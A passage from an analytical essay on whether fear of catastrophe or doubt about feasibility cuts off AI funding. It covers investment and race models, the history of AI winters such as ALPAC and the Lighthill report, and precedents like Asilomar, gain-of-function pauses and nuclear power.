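Frightening news can even make a project more attractive. Suppose an AI system does something alarming that also shows how capable it is, and the investor raises their estimate of the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent and of catastrophe from zero to 10 per cent. The expected gain rises from $10 billion to $17 billion. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) described another possible benefit to investors: companies and governments may have to buy more AI to defend themselves if it is powerful enough to threaten people.

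### Harm to everyone else

The calculation so far leaves out everyone who did not invest. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10,000 billion of damage to other people, and call this external harm D. With a 20 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent risk that success ends in catastrophe, the expected harm is

pqD = 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = $200 billion.

The investor expects to gain $8 billion while everyone else expects to lose $200 billion. If the investor had to bear 4 per cent of the harm, the expected gain would disappear.

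Making anyone pay that much is difficult. If the catastrophe happened, 4 per cent of the damage would be $400 billion. A company with $50 billion could pay only an eighth of that before going bankrupt, and limited liability means its shareholders would owe nothing towards the rest. With a 2 per cent overall chance of catastrophe, the threat of losing $50 billion reduces the expected gain by only $1 billion, from $8 billion to $7 billion.

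No lawsuit could follow a catastrophe that killed everyone. The catastrophe would also kill the investor, but professional investors don't seem to include this in their calculations. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told Axios that whether a company might end civilisation did not necessarily come up in his meetings. Investors often hedge against a danger by buying something that gains value if it happens. Nothing they could buy would help them after human extinction, so knowing about the risk does not help them choose a better portfolio.

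### When a rival will build it anyway

Some investors own so many businesses that they would suffer from almost any large disaster. A fund that would bear a tenth of the $10,000 billion of harm through its other investments would have an expected loss of $20 billion, which is more than the $8 billion it hopes to gain. If nobody else could build the AI, the fund would therefore do better to refuse to fund it.

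Now suppose that if the fund refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will take over the project and run it just as dangerously. The fund still expects to lose $18 billion if it refuses, and it earns nothing. If it invests, it expects to lose $20 billion and gain $8 billion, so it expects to be $6 billion better off than if it refused. This assumes that the fund's project would replace the rival's. If both went ahead and the competition made each more careless, investing would add to the danger.

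Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this reasoning with a model of two competitors deciding when to deploy AGI. In the model, a catastrophe caused by either one would ruin both equally, so each faces the same ruin whether it deploys or waits. The harm therefore cancels out when a competitor compares the two choices, and making the catastrophe worse gives neither a reason to wait.

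Legal liability changes this because only the competitor that caused the damage has to pay, even if a rival would have done the same. Tan finds that high enough liability can stop competitors from deploying too early, and that sharing the winner's profits can too, because winning is then worth less.

Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival will go ahead by default. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who studied the decision before a race has begun. In their model, both sides can hold back, and neither has a reason to start racing as long as the expected harm from an accident is greater than the advantage of being first.

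### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

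A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When there are n teams, these effects balance at

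s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own precautions while the others keep theirs, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. More rivals or more enmity make every team less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because ability then matters more to the result and cutting corners helps less.

The following chances of disaster come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with μ equal to 1.

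| Teams | Enmity | If no team knows anyone's capability | If every team knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because a leading team has a strong reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

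The teams in this model fully understand the danger and still take risks. But they can't quit, so the model doesn't show whether a frightened funder would keep paying. Its payoffs can be used for a rough check. If one of two teams dropped out, the other would have nobody to race and could take full precautions, and the team that quit would get a payoff of 1 − e.

When two races are equally dangerous, whether a team quits depends on how much it minds losing to a rival. Suppose each race has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In the first, μ and the enmity are both 1, and a team's expected payoff is 0.25 if it stays and 0 if it quits, so it stays. In the second, both are 0.5, and the expected payoff is 0.375 if it stays and 0.5 if it quits. The team would then rather quit than continue, although it would prefer the other team to quit first.

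### Rivals who can watch each other

Competitors can often see at least some of what their rivals are doing and respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace that neither firm controls. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety research.

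The firms care only about profit, yet they don't always race. Fudenberg and Koh compare two equilibria, one in which the firms race and one in which they keep pace with safety research. When risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When risk is moderate, both are, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects from the other. When risk is high, only keeping pace with safety research is. A firm that pauses doesn't have to rely on its rival's goodwill, because the rival has its own interest in avoiding a disaster.

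Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when they race, and by 10 per cent when they keep pace with safety research. If racing also carries a constant risk of disaster, the firms do better if both go slowly once that risk is above about 10 per cent a year, because it then outweighs the extra growth. One firm might still be tempted to race while the other goes slowly, so the conditions for an equilibrium in which both stay slow are more complicated.

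Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can develop a better AI model in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. Teams in their model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other, while firms in the later model can observe and respond to a rival. Real developers release new AI models every few months, so the later model is probably closer to their situation, although they keep much of their progress secret.

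*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. It considers two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. Vinge's claim that forbidding the technology only lets someone else get it first therefore holds only under some conditions. It is weakest when both sides think a disaster is likely and can see whether the other has stopped.

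### Is doubt the only thing that would stop the money?

In the investment model, doubt about feasibility isn't the only thing that could stop funding. The project with a 20 per cent chance of success and no risk of catastrophe has an expected gain of $10 billion. That gain disappears if the cost doubles to $20 billion, if the payoff halves to $50 billion, or if the payoff arrives a little over seven years late and the investor could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere. Such a delay is close to doubt about feasibility, since a funder may well treat a goal that is too distant as unreachable.

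A law could also stop the funding. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the project stops being worthwhile once the investor sees a 44 per cent chance that a ban will wipe out the payoff. Fear can lead to any of these changes except the delay, and perhaps to the delay too if governments demand long safety tests. Frightened voters can ask for laws, courts can award damages, and customers can refuse to buy.

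Some funders may also refuse because they think it would be wrong to pay. In his Wired essay, Joy wrote that if he came to believe his work was making the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop. An investor wouldn't need to be very selfless to turn down the project in the model. Anyone who cared more about a dollar of other people's losses than about four cents of their own would refuse, as long as they believed that refusing would prevent the harm.

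One investor's refusal changes little if another buys the same shares. But if many refuse, the company has to offer better terms to those who remain, which raises its costs. Moral objections can therefore affect a project even when most of its investors don't share them.

Defenders of the argument can reply that higher costs, damages and bans all work by making the investment less profitable. The claim then becomes that fear does not stop a profit-seeking funder until something turns it into a financial loss. This version is much easier to defend but less interesting, because it is close to the claim that people who invest for profit care about profit. It also gives no reason to think that fear can't lead to such losses.

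Defenders can add that a ban needs widespread agreement, which Bostrom thought people might never reach. Even the cautious firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep developing AI as fast as safety research allows. Because development costs nothing in that model, the model can't show whether cautious firms would spend less money or just spend the same amount more slowly.

Some people may also fund AI because they hope it will give them longer, better lives. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom concludes in a more recent paper that people alive today who want as many good years as possible should often favour reaching AGI fairly quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. He sets aside the interests of future generations, which could make a longer delay worthwhile. But by his reasoning, someone could take the danger seriously, expect to face it themselves,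 and still want the work to continue.

Doubt, like fear, has to spread before it can stop funding. If nine investors in ten decide that AGI is impossible, the tenth can keep investing, and an executive like Mark Zuckerberg, whom Meta's other shareholders can't outvote, can hold out longer than most. But if the doubters are right, those who keep funding AGI will eventually run out of money or patience, whereas those who ignore a well-founded fear may earn large profits for years before anything goes wrong, and their success will tempt others to join them.

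## What has cut AI funding in the past?

AI's funders have lost confidence several times since the Dartmouth workshop. Researchers use the term "AI winters" for the periods that followed, when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply. The name comes from a 1984 conference panel, where Roger Schank and John McDermott, who had both worked in AI through the cuts of the 1970s, warned that disappointment could return. They expected pessimism to start among researchers and spread to the press, after which funders would cut back and serious research would end, a sequence in which fear of AI played no part.

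Histories usually list two long AI winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 until well into the 1990s, along with several smaller funding cuts. The first smaller cut was to machine translation.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

During the Cold War the US government wanted to read Soviet science quickly. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers were impressed, and over the next decade the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research.

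By 1963 the three agencies were hearing conflicting opinions about the prospects of machine translation, so they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost.

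It judged quality partly by a test in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the computer's raw output, and the computer's output after a person had corrected it. The table shows how much worse readers did with the two computer versions than with the human translation.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
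| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Correcting machine translations helped, but it took up most of the time the computer was supposed to save. ALPAC asked 23 translators to translate one passage of a Russian book and correct a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34 per cent less when correcting than when translating, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. The committee warned that the sample was small.

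The US Air Force ran a translation service in which people corrected a computer's work, at about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its own human translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that hired specialists to translate at home, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English translations of Russian tend to be longer than the originals, but even if 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the office's price would have been about $21. The Air Force's figure for machine translation also left out overheads and the cost of the equipment.

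ALPAC's other main finding was that there was no shortage of human translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The whole government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, less than it had already spent trying to automate the work. The committee wrote that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need.

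ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but it did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but could not say when. The committee thought researchers should keep trying for the sake of science. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on average, so ALPAC wanted to redirect the money rather than save it.

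The agencies cut more than ALPAC had advised. In the journal *Science*, Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. Hutchins (1996), a historian of the field, notes that most funded research on computers and language at the time was aimed at full machine translation. This may be why the committee did little to protect linguistics by distinguishing it from machine translation. Funding did not stop altogether. According to Pangeanic, a translation company, some projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

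Some of the money had also gone before the report appeared. According to ALPAC's figures, the Air Force's spending on this research fell from $2.05 million in the 1964 fiscal year to $680,000 in 1965, and the CIA's listed payments to Georgetown ended in March 1963. The Air Force's budget had risen and fallen before, so the drop does not prove that it had given up on the research. But ALPAC may have confirmed doubts its sponsors already had.

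### IBM around 1960

Fear does seem to have contributed to an earlier retreat from AI, by IBM. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four applicants for the Dartmouth grant, supervised IBM programs in the late 1950s that played draughts and chess and proved geometry theorems. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, the publicity led shareholders to ask why the company was paying for such frivolous work, while IBM's marketing staff noticed that the idea of "electronic brains" frightened customers. An internal report of about 1960 recommended ending broad support for AI. IBM then began assuring people that computers could do only what they were told.

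IBM's internal report is known mainly through later histories, so it is uncertain how much IBM cut and how much each reason mattered. Shareholders who find research frivolous are worried about waste, while customers who find it frightening may worry about their jobs or authority. If the account is right, the customers' fear mattered to IBM because it could reduce sales.

IBM continued some of the work that people now call AI. Arthur Samuel kept improving his draughts program there into the 1960s. ALPAC recorded that the Air Force's translation service, fully operational from February 1964, ran on IBM's Mark II translation equipment. When the committee asked J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, about starting a commercial translation service, he said he would not advise the company to do it. By then IBM had commercial reasons for caution that were unrelated to customers' fears.

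### The Mansfield Amendment

Before he joined IBM, Licklider set up the computing office at DARPA, then called ARPA. He believed in funding people rather than projects, and he and his successors gave a few AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield thought civilian agencies should support basic science. The rule applied to every field the military funded, not just AI. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers continued to ask what the armed forces would get for their money. By 1974 open-ended AI projects had trouble finding funding.

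This cut began for political reasons and did not depend on doubts about whether AI was possible, but disappointment with the research made it worse. The roboticist Hans Moravec later told Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise any less in their next proposal. He recalled that some officials wanted to teach them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

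The cuts mainly hurt a few large laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first AI winter. Membership doesn't measure funding, but a field that grew this much had not lost all its support.

### Speech understanding

DARPA started a five-year programme in 1971 to build computers that could understand connected speech from a limited vocabulary in near real time. The best system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words. Its designers stored the sentences it might hear as a network of possible paths, and Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound. It worked well when speakers used the expected word order, but could fail when someone phrased a request differently.

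Harpy came close to the programme's original goals, but DARPA did not fund a successor. Its officials had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, and Harpy was far from that. According to some histories, DARPA cancelled a Carnegie Mellon contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. But the teams demonstrated their final systems in 1976, so it seems more likely that the programme ended on schedule and DARPA did not renew it.

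The decision was about usefulness more than feasibility. DARPA resumed funding speech research in the 1980s, and companies later built successful products on statistical methods that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM had developed in the 1970s. By 2001 the market for these products was worth about $4 billion.

### Neural networks

The closest thing to a proof of impossibility in this history applied to one approach to AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple machines that learned from examples, and predicted that they might eventually make decisions and translate languages. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, prominent AI researchers at MIT, showed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that the simplest kind of perceptron could not do some very easy tasks.

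Suppose a single artificial neuron has two inputs, each either on or off. It adds a weight a if the first is on and a weight b if the second is on, and it fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. Nobody can choose a, b and t so that it fires when exactly one input is on:

1. With both inputs off the total is 0, and the neuron must stay silent, so t must be at least 0.
2. With one input on it must fire, so a and b must each be greater than t.
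3. With both on the total is a + b, which is then greater than 2t and therefore greater than t, so the neuron fires when it should not.

Several layers of neurons can do this easily, as researchers already knew, but in the 1960s they had no good way to train such a network. The mathematics was correct, but funders and researchers drew too broad a conclusion from it. Money for neural networks, the approach behind all of today's frontier models, was then scarce for over a decade, until better training methods revived interest in the mid-1980s.

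### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was the main public funder of university science. By 1972 it was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the University of Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* says that the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to help it decide on these requests. Lighthill, a famous expert on the mathematics of fluids, said he had no previous acquaintance with AI and spent two months on the task.

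The council published Lighthill's survey with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three parts: automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". He found some respectable work in the first two, including automation programs that inferred a chemical's structure from laboratory data, but thought the third had largely failed. That part covered general problem-solving and chess programs as well as robots that moved blocks. He argued that without it, AI was hardly a single field.

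Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. A program that has n choices at each step and must plan r steps ahead faces nʳ sequences. The table shows how long a computer would need to check all these sequences at a million a second.

| Steps ahead | Sequences with 10 choices a step | Time | Sequences with 3 choices a step | Time |
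|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 243 | almost none |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years | 14 million | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 100 million trillion | 3.2 million years | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |

Faster hardware helps little. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Cutting the choices from ten to three helps a great deal. Programmers did this with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "don't give away your queen", which let a program ignore most of the possibilities.

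Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but said people had to supply them. In his view, a chess program's intelligence came from its programmers, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Even with their help, the best programs played no better than an experienced English club player. He gave the same answer to researchers encouraged by Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table. He argued that a large computer could just about manage a slow conversation on that subject, and that a broader subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

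Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest defence of AI. He replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were already working on finding and combining good heuristics. He thought nobody could yet know how far such methods would go. He also argued that the work Lighthill wanted to drop was AI's basic research, which had supplied ideas and programming languages to the other two parts of the field.

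The other replies disagreed with one another. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. He thought it would be disastrous either to refuse AI all support or to give it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh defended AI mainly for what it could teach about human thought. Donald Michie, also of Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. He compared robots to the wind tunnels that engineers use to test theories of flight, and said that people should not confuse such equipment with the science itself.

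Even Sutherland did not want a lot of money at once. He thought British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that there were too few good researchers to use £1 million immediately. Michie rejected that description of British AI.

Lighthill refused to base decisions on anything beyond the end of the twentieth century, and reported that people who had studied general-purpose systems thought them unrealistic before then. He did not say that machines would never think. He also argued that Britain, which was poorer than the United States, had to choose its research more carefully.

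The clearest warning of danger in the exchange came from Longuet-Higgins, who feared that automation would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society" if it developed without regard to the study of the human mind. He gave this as a reason to continue funding AI research.

Nobody seems to have established how much money the field lost because of the report, which included no budget. The overview attached to an archived copy describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade, though research continued in small groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. In 1983 the government began the £350 million Alvey programme for computing research, part of which went to AI. It started the programme mainly because Japan had announced an ambitious AI project.

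Lighthill had cited the American review of machine translation as evidence of AI's most notorious disappointment. His report then added to the doubts at DARPA. British and American funders were influenced by each other's pessimism, much as Schank and McDermott later described.

### The market for Lisp machines

In the 1980s companies began to pay for AI themselves. They bought or built expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts, which saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 businesses were spending more than $1 billion on AI.

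Many of these programs were written in the programming language Lisp, and several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run it quickly. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well enough, and some were faster, so customers had little reason to buy a Lisp machine. A market worth about $500 million disappeared within roughly a year, and most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s.

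Lisp machine makers lost their market because customers could run the same AI programs on cheaper hardware. Doubts about the programs themselves came a little later. Expert systems could make absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules, and they lost support partly because they were expensive to maintain. XCON, for example, eventually cost too much to update.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project

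Japan's trade and industry ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers with many processors that would reason by logic and eventually converse with people. The announcement alarmed other governments. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and in 1983 the United States began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a DARPA programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its planners wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. By 1985 the initiative was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions.

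Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987 and made cuts to its AI work that the historian Pamela McCorduck described as deep and brutal. Schwartz thought DARPA should behave like a surfer and choose the next big wave, and he did not think AI was it. He was comparing AI with other uses of the same budget, such as faster computers. A funder making that comparison can cut AI because something else looks more promising, even if he thinks AI is possible.

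Strategic Computing did produce useful results. It paid for early self-driving vehicles and for DART, a program that helped the US military plan the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of DART claimed that by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Such savings are hard to verify, and they came too late to affect Schwartz's decision.

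The Fifth Generation project spent between $300 million and $400 million, depending on the exchange rate. Its researchers built working prototypes, but few companies wanted them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialised machines lost much of their advantage, as had happened with Lisp machines. The ministry let the ten-year plan run its course. In 1992, having given up on that way of building intelligent computers, it began funding another long programme that gave more attention to neural networks and to computers that could handle incomplete information.

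### The cuts compared

The table lists the cuts in the order they began. Several had more than one reason, and the sums are only a rough guide because some are yearly budgets and others cover a whole programme or market.

| Cut | Who decided | Money involved | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at IBM, about 1960 | IBM's managers | unknown | unease among customers, complaints of waste |
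| Machine translation, mid-1960s | US agencies | about $2 million a year | poor results, high cost, little need |
| Open-ended military research, from 1969 | Congress and DARPA | unknown | politics, then unmet promises |
| Neural networks, from 1969 | funders and researchers | unknown | belief that the approach was infeasible |
| British AI, 1973 | Science Research Council | unknown | general AI thought out of reach that century |
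| Speech understanding, about 1976 | DARPA | about $3 million a year at one university | results too limited for military use |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | business customers | market of about $500 million | cheaper substitutes |
| AI within Strategic Computing, from 1987 | DARPA | part of $1 billion | slow progress, better prospects elsewhere |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Japanese government | $300–400 million in total | end of term, few customers |

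Unmet promises contributed to most of these cuts, which supports the view that doubt can stop AI funding. But the doubt was usually modest. ALPAC's members expected no useful machine translation soon, Lighthill considered only the twentieth century, and Schwartz thought other research deserved the money more. The doubts that led funders to give up on neural networks were stronger, and they turned out to be wrong.

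Cost, usefulness and politics have also stopped funding for AI work that was technically possible. The Mansfield Amendment would have restricted DARPA's open-ended research even if it had been going well, and Lisp machines did what their makers said they would.

Funding usually returned when researchers had better results to show, as with speech recognition and neural networks. In the early 1980s, governments also increased AI funding because they feared falling behind Japan, much as Vinge would later predict.

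Unease among IBM's customers is the only sign in the table that fear of AI reduced funding, and the evidence for it is thin. Funders who quietly turned down projects out of fear might have left no record, so there could be other cases. But these funders had little reason to fear the systems they stopped paying for, which mistranslated articles on space biology and lost chess games to good amateurs. Their decisions therefore cannot show what funders would do about an AI system that could cause a catastrophe.

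## Has fear ever cut off money for another technology?

Technologies that frightened people because they seemed likely to work are a fairer test of what fear does to funding. Scientists often respond to proposed funding cuts much as Vinge did to bans, by saying that somebody else will develop the technology anyway. Bostrom described this response in 2014, apparently without accepting it, and Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, quotes his description in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

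### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and she gave up the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

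By 1973 other researchers had made such experiments much easier. In July 1974 Berg and several leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could enter bacteria. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everybody observed the pause, although many scientists disliked it.

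The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution. The strictest laboratories had airlocks and required people to shower before leaving. Some experiments required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

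Scientists stopped certain experiments, but no funder abandoned the field. NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

Private investors began funding recombinant DNA work while people were still arguing about its dangers. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after its two named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, signed the letter asking for a pause. In April 1976 Boyer and a venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech, and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins soon invested $100,000.

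NIH's rules did not bind privately funded work, but they affected Genentech's plans. Copying the natural human insulin gene would have required the strictest kind of laboratory. Boyer instead hired chemists to build an artificial version, which the rules did not cover. By September 1978 Genentech and its partners had made insulin in bacteria and signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly. NIH began to relax its rules later that year. Yi argues that a different group might have made insulin first if the Asilomar conference had never happened.

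Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) report in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that some European biologists suspected the Americans of collecting the first interesting results and then using the pause to keep everyone else out. They still observed the pause and helped to plan the conference. They then built a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg, which became unnecessary almost at once because the rules had been relaxed.

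According to Berg, scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. He thought the pause had worked because the researchers themselves raised the alarm before anyone had become firmly opposed. He did not expect the method to work for later controversies, partly because many of them involved economic self-interest.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

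In 2011, NIH-funded laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus an ability it did not have. Critics feared that the experiments could cause a pandemic, while supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses posed that risk.

On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause such experiments. The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH soon allowed around half of them to continue.

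In this case a funder stopped paying for an experiment because it was dangerous, even though the funder believed it would work. The pause lasted a little over three years, until the government replaced it in December 2017 with a panel that reviewed each risky proposal. By early 2019 the panel had approved new work at both of the laboratories that had altered the bird flu virus.

No company or foreign government is known to have taken over the halted American projects. Few would have had a commercial reason to, since the experiments produced knowledge about pandemics rather than products. The pause was weakened more by how it defined the research it covered. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not apply to bat coronavirus work it supported in Wuhan through an American non-profit. After Covid-19 appeared in the same city, critics of NIH cited that decision as evidence that the controls had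 failed.

President Donald Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order also required officials to propose ways of controlling privately funded work. That summer, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some tuberculosis studies that few people had previously counted as gain-of-function research.

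### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

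In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making them would take at least a decade and a large investment. They asked researchers not to try to make them, and funders to say clearly that they would not pay for such work. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had received a grant from the National Science Foundation for work towards a mirror cell and had already given up the project.

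Philanthropists have since paid for conferences on the danger, and no large funder appears to have offered to pay for building a mirror bacterium. That is encouraging but not very surprising, since almost nobody was paying for one before. The authors did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may work as longer-lasting drugs, so chemists can pursue the most useful part of the field without creating anything alive.

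The warning came early enough that no company depended on mirror bacteria for its income and few scientists had built careers on them. The agreement will become harder to keep if the work gets cheaper.

### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, and researchers hoped to use them to treat diabetes, paralysis and many other conditions. Obtaining them normally meant destroying a human embryo a few days old. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing groups of cells, known as lines. His administration counted more than 60 lines, but only about 21 proved usable.

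Bush and his supporters thought it morally wrong to destroy embryos, and their case did not depend on the research being dangerous or unlikely to succeed. The limits show what happens when one large funder refuses on principle to pay for a technology that others can still fund.

Companies and private donors continued to fund stem-cell research, and in November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for it, to be spent over about ten years. That came to roughly $300 million a year, while NIH spent about $42 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2007 fiscal year. Lawsuits held up most of California's money until 2007.

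President Barack Obama removed Bush's limits in March 2009. By then researchers in Japan and the United States had learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic ones. Many laboratories switched to this method because it was easier and avoided the moral argument.

### Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and geoengineering

Fear can also stop investment by making a technology more expensive. The clearest example is nuclear power in the United States. More than half of the public supported its expansion in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The think tank CNAS (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide.

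The accident cannot explain all of the American decline. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, found that every American reactor completed by then had been started by 1978, before the accident, except for two begun in 2013. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators had been making safety rules stricter, sometimes while a plant was half built. At that price, electricity companies had reason to stop ordering reactors even if they weren't afraid of radiation.

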